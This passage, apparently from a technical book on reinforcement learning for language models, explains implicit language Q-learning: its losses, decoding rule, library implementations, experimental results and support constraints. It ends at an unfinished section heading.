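The official code, Sea-Snell's *Implicit Language Q Learning*, stores each conversation as a list of alternating utterances. Only the agent's utterances carry a reward. The code also accepts a separate reward at every token, but the experiments set this to a constant 0. It includes simulated environments, but uses them only to evaluate finished agents.

Developers train the behaviour model $\pi_\beta$ to predict the agent's tokens in every logged conversation, good or bad. On the shop's log, it would learn to open with an apology half the time and a question the other half.

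A second transformer estimates the values. At each position in the text, its hidden state, a list of numbers, feeds three small networks called heads. One head outputs the state value $V$. The other two each output a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, and training uses the lower of the two estimates, as in IQL. The Q-values used to train $V$ come from a third transformer, the target network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the value transformer's weights.

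The Q heads can have more parameters than the transformer they are attached to. In trlX, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, each head has two layers, with a middle layer twice as wide as the hidden state. GPT-2 small has a hidden state of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one Q head needs about 78 million parameters. Two Q heads therefore have more parameters than the transformer, which has about 124 million. The V head has just over one million.

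Sea-Snell recommends training the behaviour model first, then training the values from its weights with the cloning loss switched off. Developers can also train both together by giving the cloning loss a weight of 1. Unlike KL-control, which needs the prior's probabilities in every training target, ILQL doesn't use the behaviour model's probabilities in its value targets.

### History in place of state

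For simulated robots, IQL's networks take only the current positions and speeds as input. These are enough to predict what happens next, but the latest message in a conversation rarely is. If a customer writes "Yes", the right response depends on what the clerk asked, and perhaps on how angry the customer sounded earlier.

ILQL therefore replaces the state $s$ with the history $h_i$, all the text before the agent's $i$-th token. This makes the Bellman backup valid again, even though the history doesn't reveal the customer's mood. Suppose that after some exchange, 60% of customers are still calm and 40% are furious. The transcript doesn't show which kind a given customer is, but the transcript and the clerk's next words still determine the probability of each possible reply. The value of the history is an average over both kinds of customer. If the next reply is full of capital letters, the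 customer is more likely to be furious, so the longer history has a different value.

In the code's version of the word game Wordle, the history contains the complete state. The state is the set of letter constraints the player has learned so far, all of which follow from the earlier guesses and colours. At each turn, the program draws a random word that satisfies these constraints and uses it to colour the guess. No secret word is fixed at the start, so nothing relevant is hidden.

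A transformer suits this change because it already predicts each token from all the text before it. The approach needs no separate model of the customer's hidden mood, but the network still has to learn which parts of a long history matter.

### One pass for all the backups

The loss for a recorded conversation adds up three terms at each of the agent's tokens:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \Big[ \big(r_i + \gamma V_\theta(h_{i+1}) - Q_\theta(h_i,a_i)\big)^2 + L_2^\tau\big(\bar{Q}(h_i,a_i) - V_\theta(h_i)\big) + \alpha\, C_i \Big]$$

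$\theta$ stands for the weights of the value transformer and its heads, and $\bar{Q}$ is the lower of the target network's two estimates. $C_i$ is the penalty on unrecorded tokens, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The first two terms are IQL's losses, with histories instead of states. In practice, each Q head has its own squared-error term.

A robot-control program usually draws unrelated steps from across the dataset and evaluates each one separately. ILQL can process a whole conversation at once because, at each position, the transformer uses only the tokens up to that point. One pass over the finished late-parcel exchange therefore gives the same values as eight separate passes, each over the text before one of the clerk's eight choices.

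The targets come from the same pass. For the token "Which", the target is $0 + 0.99\,V$, with $V$ read one position later. For the end of the turn after "Which order?", $V$ is read at the position after the customer's reply. trlX does this by listing the positions where the agent acts, so the customer's words are part of the text but never count as actions. After the last action, the next value is 0. All eight backups can run in parallel because the recorded conversation contains every history they use.

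This saves computation, but the reward still moves back only one token at a time, and the slowly updated target network delays each step. Generalisation between similar histories can shorten the process.

### Decoding without a trained actor

IQL normally finishes by training an actor with advantage-weighted regression. ILQL skips this step and applies the weights while generating text:

$$\log \pi(a|h) = \log \pi_\beta(a|h) + \beta\big(Q(h,a) - V(h)\big) - \log Z(h)$$

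$Z(h)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To write a reply, a program passes the history through the behaviour model and the value transformer, adds $\beta$ times the advantage to each token's log-probability, and samples a token. It appends the token to the history and repeats until the turn ends.

The resulting policy has the same formula as the ideal solution of advantage-weighted regression, but developers can choose $\beta$ after training and try several values on the same networks. Setting $\beta = 0$ returns the behaviour model unchanged. Applying the advantages at decoding also prevents a few heavily weighted steps from dominating the training of the policy.

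Subtracting the state value $V$ has no effect on the choice of token, because $V$ is the same for every token at a given position and normalizing by $Z(h)$ cancels it. Training uses $V$ to compute the backups, but the decoding rule could omit it.

Choosing $\beta$ after training creates a theoretical problem, because it changes the text but not the policy that the learned values assume. *AlignIQL* (2024) studies this mismatch in IQL generally. It treats policy extraction as an optimisation problem in which the policy must agree with the one that the Q-function implies. The solution is again a reweighted behaviour policy, with weights that depend on $Q$, $V$ and multipliers from the constraint. Advantage-weighted regression validly extracts the policy only when a certain multiplier is below 0. ILQL's decoding rule has the same exponential form but is applied without checking any such condition,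 so its values are more useful for comparing tokens than for predicting the final system's return.

### Why the whole vocabulary is a problem

The offline reinforcement learning library d3rlpy describes IQL as avoiding "ever querying values of unseen actions". ILQL's training targets also avoid such queries, but its decoding rule requires $Q(h,a)$ for all 50,257 vocabulary entries.

At each recorded position, the squared-error term trains only one of these outputs in each Q head, the one for the recorded token, and leaves the other 50,256 without a target. The last layer of a Q head has a separate row of weights for each token. If "Congratulations" never occurs as a clerk's token in the log, the squared error never changes its row. Its Q-value is then a random starting row multiplied by features that keep changing as the network learns about other tokens. A token that is common elsewhere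 in the log has a trained row, but its value may still be wrong in a history where no clerk used it.

Snell and colleagues borrowed their remedy from conservative Q-learning (CQL):

$$C_i = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q_\theta(h_i,a')} - Q_\theta(h_i,a_i)$$

$C_i$ is the standard loss for next-token prediction, with Q-values in place of the language model's scores. Let $q(b|h_i)$ be the probability of token $b$ under a softmax over the Q-values. Minimising $C_i$ lowers the Q-value of each unrecorded token $b$ in proportion to $q(b|h_i)$ and raises the Q-value of the recorded token $a_i$ in proportion to $1 - q(a_i|h_i)$. An unrecorded token with an overestimated Q-value has a large $q$, so its Q-value falls the most.

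If a token never follows a given history, no other loss term raises its Q-value, which keeps falling, more and more slowly, until the token's share of the softmax is negligible. If one recorded token has a Q-value of 1 and the 50,256 unrecorded tokens all have the same value, that value must fall to about −14 before their combined share drops to 1%. Returns in the shop's case lie between 0 and 1, so −14 isn't an estimate of any return, but it doesn't need to be, since the aim is to keep those tokens out of the text.

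For recorded tokens, the penalty competes with the squared error. Let $y_b$ be the average target for token $b$. If the network can fit every value separately, setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives

$$Q(h,b) = y_b + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q(b|h)}{\pi_\beta(b|h)}\right)$$

A recorded token's Q-value can rise by at most $\alpha/2$, but it can fall much further if the token is rare in the data. Suppose one token is worth 1, the only other recorded token is worth 0, and the unrecorded tokens no longer have any effect. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the good token's Q-value is about 0.72 if it makes up 10% of the data, −0.65 if it makes up 1%, and −2.55 if it makes up 0.1%. At 1%, the good token ranks below the worthless one, but reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01 raises its Q-value to about 0.67.

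So the CQL term also suppresses rare tokens whose results are in the log. Stopping training well before the unrecorded tokens are fully suppressed, as is usual, weakens this effect, and the decoding rule already gives rare tokens a low probability. But the lowered Q-values also feed into $V$, and through $V$ into the values of earlier tokens. A large $\alpha$ can therefore hide the rare good continuations that repeated backups are supposed to find.

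The penalty directly lowers values only for histories in the log. Once the system has written a few tokens, the history is usually new, so the low values have to generalise to it.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the behaviour model begins a reply to a complaint with "Sorry" with probability 0.60, "Which" with probability 0.39 and "Congratulations" with probability 0.01. The network correctly estimates the advantages of "Sorry" and "Which" as −0.2 and 0.3. There is no good evidence about "Congratulations", and the network wrongly estimates its advantage as 2.0.

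At $\beta = 1$, the unnormalised weight of "Congratulations" is $0.01 \times e^{2}$, or 0.074, against 0.491 for "Sorry" and 0.526 for "Which". At $\beta = 4$, it is $0.01 \times e^{8}$, or 29.8, against 0.270 and 1.295. Dividing by the totals gives these probabilities:

| Decoding rule | "Sorry" | "Which" | "Congratulations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model alone | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 45% | 48% | 7% |
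| $\beta = 4$ | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Top-p filter at 0.95, then $\beta = 4$ | 17% | 83% | 0% |

Top-p filtering keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold and discards the rest. Here "Sorry" and "Which" together have probability 0.99, so a threshold of 0.95 removes "Congratulations". With the error gone, the large $\beta$ has the intended effect and most replies begin with the question.

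A low probability under the behaviour model gives limited protection because it lowers a token's score by a fixed amount, while $\beta$ multiplies the error. For "Congratulations" to match the score of "Which", its advantage must be about 4.0 at $\beta = 1$ but only 1.2 at $\beta = 4$. As in IQL, larger rewards have the same effect as a larger $\beta$.

The CQL term targets the overestimated advantage directly. If it lowers the advantage of "Congratulations" from 2.0 to 0.1, the token's probability at $\beta = 4$ falls from 95% to about 1%, and no filter is needed. A filter such as top-p ignores values, so it would have removed the best reply if the advantage of 2.0 had been correct.

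With a real vocabulary, many small errors can do as much damage as one large one. Suppose thousands of rare tokens share 1% of the probability, and all tokens, rare and common, have a true advantage of 0. If the rare tokens' advantage estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, their combined weight grows on average by a factor of $e^{\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, their share rises from 1% to about 7% at $\beta = 4$ and 48% at $\beta = 6$. Even at $\beta = 4$, the chance of at least one rare token in 20 is about 76%, compared with 18% for the behaviour model. Errors from one shared network aren't fully independent, but this rapid growth explains why a modest increase in $\beta$ can turn fluent text into nonsense.

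Clipping Q-values to known limits on the return is another safeguard. In the shop's task no return can exceed 1, so if $V$ is 0.5, an advantage of 2.0 implies an impossible Q-value of 2.5. Capping Q-values at 1 during decoding would reduce the advantage of "Congratulations" to 0.5 and its probability at $\beta = 4$ to 4.5%. AgileRL's *Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL)*, which documents another library's implementation, lists optional upper and lower limits for clipping Q-values, both off by default.

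### Settings and cost

The default values in AgileRL's implementation and the configuration of a trlX run on Pythia-2.7B, an open language model, give an idea of typical settings. The trlX configuration appears in Weights & Biases' *trlx LORA support*.

| Setting | AgileRL default | trlX run on Pythia-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Expectile $\tau$ | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CQL weight $\alpha$ | Not among the listed parameters | 0.1 |
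| Decoding $\beta$ | Not among the listed parameters | 4, keeping the 20 highest-scoring tokens |
| Movement of the target per update | 0.5% | 0.1%, once every five steps |

Both values of $\tau$ are low compared with the 0.9 that IQL needed in the ant mazes. When good tokens are rare, these settings are closer to single-step RL than to Q-learning within the support, and much of the preference for better tokens then comes from a large $\beta$ at decoding.

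The parameter names can mislead anyone copying settings between programs. In both libraries, "alpha" sets how fast the target moves, not the CQL weight. AgileRL's "beta" controls the weights in advantage-weighted regression, and its default of 0 gives plain behavior cloning.

ILQL needs extra compute and memory because it uses additional transformers. Training uses the behaviour model, the value transformer and a target copy of the value transformer. The target copy takes up memory but needs no gradients, and the behaviour model needs no further updates if developers have trained it beforehand. During generation, the behaviour model and the value transformer must both process every new token.

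### Where trlX departs from the paper

trlX removes most of this overhead by using a single transformer. The ordinary language-model output and the three value heads all read the same hidden state, so one pass per token supplies both the log-probabilities and the advantages. AgileRL keeps a separate policy model, with options to skip it during training or run it without gradients.

In trlX, the value functions and the behaviour model share a transformer. trlX adds the value losses and the language-model loss together, and all of them can change the shared weights. An update that improves the Q-values may therefore alter the behaviour model's probabilities, which are supposed to be a stable record of how people in the log write. The paper's design avoids this dependence. In trlX, the language-model loss counteracts it, but how well depends on how heavily that loss is weighted relative to the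 value losses.

trlX can also train the language-model output with advantage weights, using a training $\beta$ separate from the decoding one. If both are above 0, the advantage counts twice. In the ideal case, a training $\beta$ of 1 and a decoding $\beta$ of 4 give the same policy as a decoding $\beta$ of 5 applied to a cloned model. The model whose probabilities should restrain the critic would already reflect the critic's preferences.

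trlX also uses a smaller target network. It copies only the Q heads and places the copies on top of the current transformer, so the targets shift whenever the transformer changes, even if the copied heads stay fixed. The copies can also lag far behind the trained heads. The Pythia run's learning-rate schedule covers 1,000 steps, with an update every five steps that moves the copies 0.1% of the way toward the trained heads. If training stopped after those 200 updates, 82% of each copied weight would still come from its starting value. trlX also reads its Q-values from these copies during decoding, so the text would depend on heads close to their random initial state and on how well the shared transformer had adapted to them. The trlX model class sets the same update rate to 0.99 by default, which makes each update almost a full copy.

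The order of filtering matters most for the support constraint. trlX adds the advantages before keeping the 20 tokens with the highest totals. In the example, keeping the top two in this order at $\beta = 4$ would discard "Sorry", the behaviour model's most probable token, and leave "Congratulations" with 96% of the probability. With a whole vocabulary and the same $\beta$, a token with a behaviour probability of one in a million needs an erroneous advantage of only about 3.3 to match a token with a probability of 0.6 and an advantage of 0. Because the filter removes tokens with low totals, it is least likely to remove those whose advantages are overestimated.

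Developers can restore the protection by applying top-k or top-p to the behaviour model's probabilities before adding the advantages. trlX already has an optional mask that works in this order. It forbids certain tokens after a given token by setting their scores to minus infinity before the code adds the advantages, so a high Q-value can't make them eligible again. This suits tasks with known illegal moves. Ordinary conversation has no list of forbidden words for every position, so the cut-off has to come from the behaviour model.

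## How implicit language Q-learning performed in experiments

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on the word game Wordle, conversations about pictures, and Reddit comments. Every experiment used GPT-2 small or a network of the same size, so the results come from an early generation of language models. The comparisons between methods are still useful because they help separate the effect of repeated backups from the effect of having a value function at all.

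### A fork built into Wordle

Snell and colleagues proposed Wordle as a benchmark because they thought a lack of reliable simulated evaluations had slowed research on reinforcement learning for dialogue. A Wordle player has six attempts to guess a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, colours show which letters are in the word and which are in the right place. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess. A program can play the other side of the game exactly, so the scores don't depend on a model of human behaviour.

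The first dataset was synthetic and reproduced the trap from the film-review example. The best games made up 9% of the data. Another 45.5% began like the best games but then went badly, and the remaining 45.5% took a different course with middling results. The shared opening was therefore followed by a bad continuation about five times as often as by a good one.

Suppose, using invented returns, that the best games score −1, the middling ones −3 and the bad ones −5, and that the best and bad games share an opening, with five bad games for every best one. Single-step RL values that opening at the average of its continuations, $(-1 - 5 \times 5)/6$, or about −4.3, so it chooses the middling branch instead. In the experiment, the Q-values from single-step RL also favoured the middling branch, while those from ILQL favoured the branch that leads to the best games.

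Repeated backups alone don't guarantee the right choice, because the expectile also has to be high enough. With the invented returns, the value of the shared opening is about −3.7 at $\tau = 0.7$, below the alternative's −3, and about −2.4 at $\tau = 0.9$, above it. The shared opening has the higher value once $\tau$ exceeds $5/6$.

The synthetic test confirms that the mechanism works on language-like sequences. It can't show how often real data contain such forks, because the researchers put this one there on purpose.

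### Games from Twitter

The second Wordle dataset came from games people posted on Twitter. A shared result shows only the coloured squares, so Snell and colleagues filled in guesses that fitted the colours. The data therefore reflect how quickly people narrowed down the word, but not their actual vocabulary.

ILQL scored −2.13, single-step RL −2.23 and supervised fine-tuning −2.61. ILQL averaged about 0.5 fewer wrong guesses per game than fine-tuning, but only 0.1 fewer than single-step RL. Single-step RL achieved 79% of ILQL's gain over fine-tuning without repeated policy improvement.

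This is roughly what one would expect if good and bad openings in human games don't differ in the way the synthetic ones did. A guess that rules out many words helps whoever plays the rest of the game, however well they play. The average outcome after a guess is then a reasonable guide to which guess is best, and stopping after one improvement loses little.

### Asking about a picture

Visual Dialogue is a collection of conversations about photographs. One person sees only a caption and asks questions, and the other sees the photograph and answers. Snell and colleagues trained agents to ask the questions, using three reward functions. The standard one rewards questions that help identify the photograph. The other two also penalise yes-or-no questions, one more strictly than the other.

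ILQL brought no gain on the standard reward. This fits poorly with the project page, where Snell and colleagues describe ILQL as generally better than the baselines in each setting. But the result isn't very surprising, because the people in the dataset were already trying to find out what was in the picture. Their questions suited the standard reward fairly well, so a model that imitated them had little left to improve.

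Yes/no questions are common in the training data, so the data is a poor source of demonstrations when those questions are penalized. ILQL clearly outperformed imitation in this setting. The last column of the table gives each method's improvement over fine-tuning as a percentage of ILQL's improvement.

| Method | Score with the yes/no penalty | Share of ILQL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 100% |
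| Single-step RL | −5.91 | 94% |
| ILQL values, advantage-weighted extraction | −5.96 | 93% |
| Ψ-learning | −10.05 | 15% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −10.85 | 0% |

Single-step RL again comes close. The structure of the penalty probably explains most of this. The first word of a question often determines whether it invites a yes or a no. Questions that start with "Is" or "Are" usually do, unlike those that start with "What" or "How". The penalty then comes a few tokens later, at the end of the same question.

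Later rounds hardly affect the choice between an open question and a yes/no question. Suppose each yes/no question carries a 2-point penalty, and asking one now has no effect on which questions follow. Single-step RL predicts too low a return because it evaluates later rounds as if the agent will keep asking yes/no questions at the human rate. This error is the same for every possible first word, so it cancels when the words are compared. The open question still has an advantage of 2 over the yes/no question, as it would under the best policy. Single-step RL can therefore remove the penalised questions one at a time, even though its return estimates don't account for removing them all.

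This experiment is strong evidence that token-level values can move a language model away from common behaviour in its data. It is much weaker evidence that repeated backups help, since the task hardly needs them.

### Other ways of learning and using token values

The advantage-weighted variant replaces ILQL's decoding rule with IQL's usual last step, training a policy to imitate the better actions. The score fell by only 0.39, but performance became far more sensitive to the settings. This fits the weakness of advantage-weighted regression that Park and colleagues later found on simulated robots.

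Ψ-learning, the soft Q-learning method from the KL-control work on chatbots, scored −10.05, barely better than fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues found it unstable and say that further tuning might improve it, so this score shouldn't be treated as the method's best. Ψ-learning may also have had a harder task than ILQL, because its values must account for both the penalty on yes/no questions and how improbable all later text is.

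Snell and colleagues also compared ILQL with per-token conservative Q-learning (CQL) and a decision transformer. Per-token CQL has the penalty on unrecorded tokens that ILQL adopted, but uses an ordinary Q-learning backup instead of the expectile, so it is the closest test of whether the expectile adds anything to the penalty. A decision transformer has no Bellman backup. It learns to predict actions from the text and the return that followed, and at run time the developer conditions it on a high return. Snell and colleagues report that ILQL generally performed better and was more stable to train than its baselines.

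### Ranking whole utterances

*CHAI* (2022), an earlier offline method for task-oriented dialogue, treats a complete utterance as one action. A language model samples several replies, a Q-function scores them, and the system sends the highest-scoring one.

In the comparison by Snell and colleagues, this approach matched ILQL's score but took more than twice as long to generate text, because it writes several replies and discards all but one, whereas ILQL writes only one.

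The equal score suggests that using token-level values did not produce better questions than searching over a handful of samples. This makes sense for yes/no questions, because if a model asks open questions 30% of the time, five samples have an 83% chance of including at least one, and the Q-function only has to score it highest. If the model asked open questions 5% of the time, that chance would fall to 23%. ILQL could still produce the rarer question by raising the probability of its first word, if its value estimate for that word was right.

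Utterance-level values need fewer backups than token-level values, ten instead of 80 in a conversation with ten questions of eight tokens each. But the Q-function then has to estimate values for whole sentences, almost none of which were in its training data. Neither approach is obviously right, and on this evidence the practical reason to use ILQL is that it is faster.

### Noisy rewards on Reddit

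The Reddit experiments trained models to write non-toxic comments or comments that would attract upvotes. These rewards depend on subjective judgement. Two people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and the same joke can do well in one thread and badly in another.

Snell and colleagues argue that offline RL suits such high-variance rewards, and report that ILQL could optimise them effectively. The obvious alternative, filtered fine-tuning, imitates only the examples with the highest rewards. This works well when the reward is reliable, but when it is noisy, the filter keeps some bad comments that happened to score well and discards some good ones that happened to score poorly.

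Suppose half the comments in a dataset are friendly and half are sarcastic. Raters accept 90% of the friendly comments and 60% of the sarcastic ones. Keeping only accepted comments leaves a dataset that is 60% friendly and 40% sarcastic. Raters would accept 78% of the comments from a model that imitates this dataset perfectly, only slightly more than the 75% they accept in the original data. A stricter threshold can't help, because the accepted sarcastic comments have the same reward as the accepted friendly ones.

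A Q-function trained with squared error learns the two averages, 0.9 and 0.6. The decoding rule can then amplify the difference of 0.3. The model writes friendly comments 77% of the time at $\beta = 4$. Raising $\beta$ to 10 increases this to 95%, which brings the acceptance rate up to about 89%.

A decision transformer has the same problem as the filter. If the developer asks for an accepted comment, the model reproduces the mix of comments that led to acceptance, which is again 60% friendly and 40% sarcastic.

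The advantage comes from averaging over noisy outcomes before choosing, which single-step RL does too, so it doesn't require repeated backups. It also depends on the network generalising across similar comments. Almost every comment in the log is unique and has one observed reward, so a network that memorised individual comments would learn the noise along with the signal.

Reddit users never voted on the generated comments, so a model had to predict their votes. A high score can therefore mean that a comment is good, or that it has features the model scores too highly.

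### How the evaluation affects the margins

Simulated partners raise a similar problem in Visual Dialogue. Snell and colleagues trained ILQL without a simulator, but despite their doubts about simulating human replies, they used a model to answer the agent's questions when scoring it. Such a model has learned from answers to human questions, so there is less reason to trust its answers as the agent's questions become less like human ones. A strongly optimised agent is the most likely to ask such unusual questions.

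The researchers also reported each method at the best settings they found. This avoids judging a method by poorly chosen settings, but it inflates the scores somewhat, and more so for a method with more settings to try. Suppose two methods are equally good and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of ten evaluations of the first would exceed the true value by about 0.15 on average, and the best of three evaluations of the second by about 0.08, so the first would appear better by about 0.07. For comparison, ILQL's lead over single-step RL on the Twitter games was 0.10.

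The same concern applies to the small gaps between the methods that use value functions, but the gap of more than five points between ILQL and fine-tuning on yes/no questions is far too large for selection to explain.

A shop that has only a log can't choose settings this way, because running ten versions of its agent and keeping the one with the best average return requires a simulator or a willingness to test them on customers. Sensitivity to settings is therefore a practical drawback, and ILQL's greater stability compared with advantage-weighted extraction may matter more than the 0.39 points between them.

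### What a large $\beta$ costs

At high $\beta$, the generated text became less diverse and overlapped less with the human-written reference text.

A fall in word overlap with the human reference is partly a sign of success when the reward favors something other than what people did. If a person asked "Is it sunny?" and the agent asks "What is the weather like?", the agent's question fits the reward but shares few words with the reference. A question that no longer makes sense can also have low overlap, so the metric can't distinguish the two cases.

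The loss of diversity is harder to justify. A large $\beta$ turns small differences in value into large differences in probability. Suppose ten open questions are equally likely under the behaviour model, and one has an estimated advantage 0.5 above the other nine. The agent asks that question 15% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 45% at $\beta = 4$, and 94% at $\beta = 10$, whether the difference is real or an error in the network's estimate. So an agent can get a good average score by asking almost the same question about every picture.

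The KL-control chatbots had similarly elicited higher rewards but received much lower ratings for diversity. Lowering $\beta$ in ILQL recovers some of the variety but also reduces the reward.

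## What a support constraint means for text

The theory behind batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning concerns policies that stay within the support of the behaviour policy. But a language model's softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so the support constraint, taken literally, excludes no tokens.

### Every token is in the support

IQL's values can't exceed the value of the best action for which $\pi_\beta(a|s) > 0$. If $\pi_\beta$ is GPT-2, all 50,257 tokens meet this condition in every state, so the upper bound is the unconstrained optimum. The clerks who wrote the log presumably have a narrower support, but nobody can observe it. A word missing from 1,000 replies may have a true probability of zero, but it may also have a probability of 0.001 per reply, in which case it had a 37% chance of not appearing.

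In practice, a support constraint needs either a cut-off, a penalty on improbable tokens, or lowered Q-values, as in ILQL. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, define support with a cut-off. Their policies give zero probability to any action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below $\epsilon$. Lowering $\epsilon$ admits more policies, perhaps including better ones, but these policies can also reach states where the data are sparse and the value errors are large.

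Their theoretical bound on this risk depends on the rarest state that such a policy can reach. In text, only one sequence of tokens leads to each history, so the history's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a 20-token reply in which every token just passes the cut-off has a probability of $10^{-40}$. The bound grows with the inverse of this probability, so it is useless here. A cut-off on single tokens therefore doesn't keep whole replies likely.

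### Most histories occur once

Suppose clerks choose among ten equally likely tokens at each position. There are then 100,000 possible five-token openings, so even in a log of 100,000 replies to the same complaint, each opening appears once on average. Real text is often more predictable than this, but real complaints also differ, so the histories diverge before the clerk writes anything.

When a history occurs only once in the log, it has only one recorded next token. The expectile of a single value is that value for any $\tau$, so $V(h) = Q(h,a)$. If a network fitted every history separately, it would learn the return each conversation happened to have. Every recorded token would have an advantage of 0, and raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.99 would change nothing.

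Any improvement must come from generalising across similar histories. Kostrikov and colleagues also rely on generalisation for robots, but robots return to nearly the same positions. Suppose 100 complaints differ only in the order number. A network that ignores the number fits one state value to all 100 replies. If half of them open with the question worth 0.8 and half with the apology worth 0.4, the expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is 0.76, just as if one state had occurred 100 times.

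A network can also generalise across histories that it should distinguish. Suppose clerks write "Thanks" to customers who have supplied an order number and "Sorry" to those who have lost it, and these cases end well 80% and 40% of the time. A network that can't tell the two groups apart will value "Thanks" at 0.8 and "Sorry" at 0.4, as though clerks could have used either word with any customer. The resulting policy will thank customers for an order number even when they have lost it. This resembles the bias towards lucky transitions, but IQL's separate state value doesn't remove it, because "Thanks" does precede better outcomes across the combined group.

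### Rare good tokens

Suppose the network groups histories correctly, and in one group a single token is worth 1 while every other token is worth 0. If clerks used the good token 0.1% of the time, the expectile formula with $p = 0.001$ gives a state value of about 0.009 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.09 at $\tau = 0.99$, although the best action in the support is worth 1. The state value would not reach 0.5 until $\tau = 0.999$. So IQL's implicit constraint depends on how often people chose an action, as well as whether they ever chose it.

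A large $\beta$ at decoding only partly makes up for this. If the Q-values are correct, a policy with $\beta = 10$ picks the good token 96% of the time once it reaches this position. But at $\tau = 0.9$, the backups still pass a value of 0.009 to the tokens before it, so the policy may never choose the tokens that lead there.

A low frequency can rest on weak or strong evidence. A rate of 0.001 can mean one success in 1,000 conversations, which may have been luck, or 1,000 successes in a million, which is strong evidence that the token works. The expectile is 0.009 in both cases. A learner could distinguish them by counting examples, but it would first need a rule for which histories to treat as the same.

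### The price of a 1% token

The practical constraints differ greatly in how they handle an unlikely token. If a token has a prior probability of 0.01 and all the other tokens have equal rewards, a policy under a pure support constraint can give that token all the probability as soon as its estimated reward slightly exceeds theirs.

A KL penalty makes the token's prior probability matter. For any two options, the best policy under the penalty satisfies

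$$\frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi(a_2)} = \frac{p(a_1)}{p(a_2)}\, e^{(r_1 - r_2)/c}$$

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, derives this ratio for complete outputs, and the same algebra holds for a single token. For the 1% token to reach half the probability, its scaled reward $r/c$ must exceed that of the tokens holding the other 99% by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. With $c = 2$, as in the dialogue experiments, its reward would have to be 9.2 higher. The shop's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the token can reach half only if $c$ is below about 0.22.

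The table compares the rules for this token and for a much rarer one, when the most likely token has a probability of 0.6.

| Rule | Prior probability 0.01 | Prior probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Any probability above zero | Free to use | Free to use |
| Absolute cut-off at 0.001 | Free to use | Excluded |
| At least 30% as likely as the top token | Excluded | Excluded |
| KL penalty | Needs a scaled lead of 4.6 for half the probability | Needs a scaled lead of 13.8 |

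Under the KL penalty, each tenfold drop in a token's probability raises the required lead by only about 2.3, so even a nonsensical token needs only a moderately larger overestimate.

### The argument over support matching

Kumar and colleagues argued for restricting the learned policy to the support of the behaviour policy without restricting the probabilities within it. If the behaviour policy is close to uniform, a policy that must resemble it will also act almost at random, even when the data are good enough to learn something much better. Their algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), constrains an actor with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares samples of actions from two policies. They found that, with few samples, comparing the actor with the behaviour policy gives about the same MMD as comparing it with a uniform distribution over the behaviour policy's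 support. The constraint therefore does little to stop the actor from changing how often it takes each supported action.

On data from partly trained robot policies, BEAR consistently beat BCQ, whose scores were often close to those of behavior cloning. KL-control usually did no better than cloning. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with a KL penalty in BEAR, the modified version did well on some data, including optimal demonstrations, but worse on medium-quality data, even after they tuned it by hand.

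Within months, BEAR co-author George Tucker and two colleagues replied in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019). They compared four measures of divergence, tuning each separately, and found none consistently better than the others. They also briefly tried two measures designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit. With BEAR's recommended threshold, the weight on its penalty kept rising during training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint and that BEAR was in effect applying a strong penalty. Wu and colleagues also warn that reusing settings tuned for MMD can make KL look worse than it is.

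*BRAC+* (2021) found that KL generally outperformed MMD. The gap was widest on data that mixed medium and expert behaviour, where MMD gave low penalties to actions outside the data. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the case for using MMD as a support constraint is largely empirical.

These objections count against MMD more than against support limits, and text generation doesn't need MMD. For a robot, Kumar and colleagues could only approximate the set of policies that avoid actions with probability below $\epsilon$. But a language model outputs a probability for every token, so a program can apply the cut-off directly, although these probabilities are estimates.

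Wu and colleagues suggest that the distinction hardly mattered in their experiments because noise in a robot's behaviour may lead it to many different states without producing many different actions in any one state. They expect support matching to matter more in smaller state spaces, or in contextual bandits, where the learner makes one choice per context. Text deep in a long conversation resembles the robot data, because each history has only one recorded next token. The first token of a reply to a common request is closer to the bandit case, because many clerks have faced nearly the same choice.

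Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, later defended support constraints on different grounds. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them dangerous, so a single penalty for departing from the data is either too weak at the light or too strong on the highway. In a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms, CQL and advantage-weighted regression got stuck in the rooms, where most recorded moves were poor. With weaker penalties, the policies hit walls in the hallways. A version of CQL with an approximate support constraint succeeded 80% of the time. Singh and colleagues also show that the D4RL datasets lack this uneven variety, which may explain why methods that match the whole distribution did so well on them.

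Text has this uneven variety within a single sentence. After "Thank", the next token is almost always "you", and a token with probability 0.01 is probably a mistake. At the start of a reply, there might be 100 good openings, each with probability 0.01. Under a KL penalty, the mistake needs the same scaled lead to receive half the probability as any one of the openings does, 4.6. The relative threshold excludes the mistake but keeps all 100 openings, since each is as likely as the top token.

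A support limit works better than a KL penalty when the log contains many poor choices and enough good ones for the learner to estimate their values accurately. If the value estimates are noisy, a KL penalty is safer because a small overestimate changes the probabilities only slightly. With a support limit alone, the same error can put all the probability on one token. For language, filtering tokens before adding the advantages, as in the earlier top-p example, is a sensible compromise.

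### When the other speaker replies

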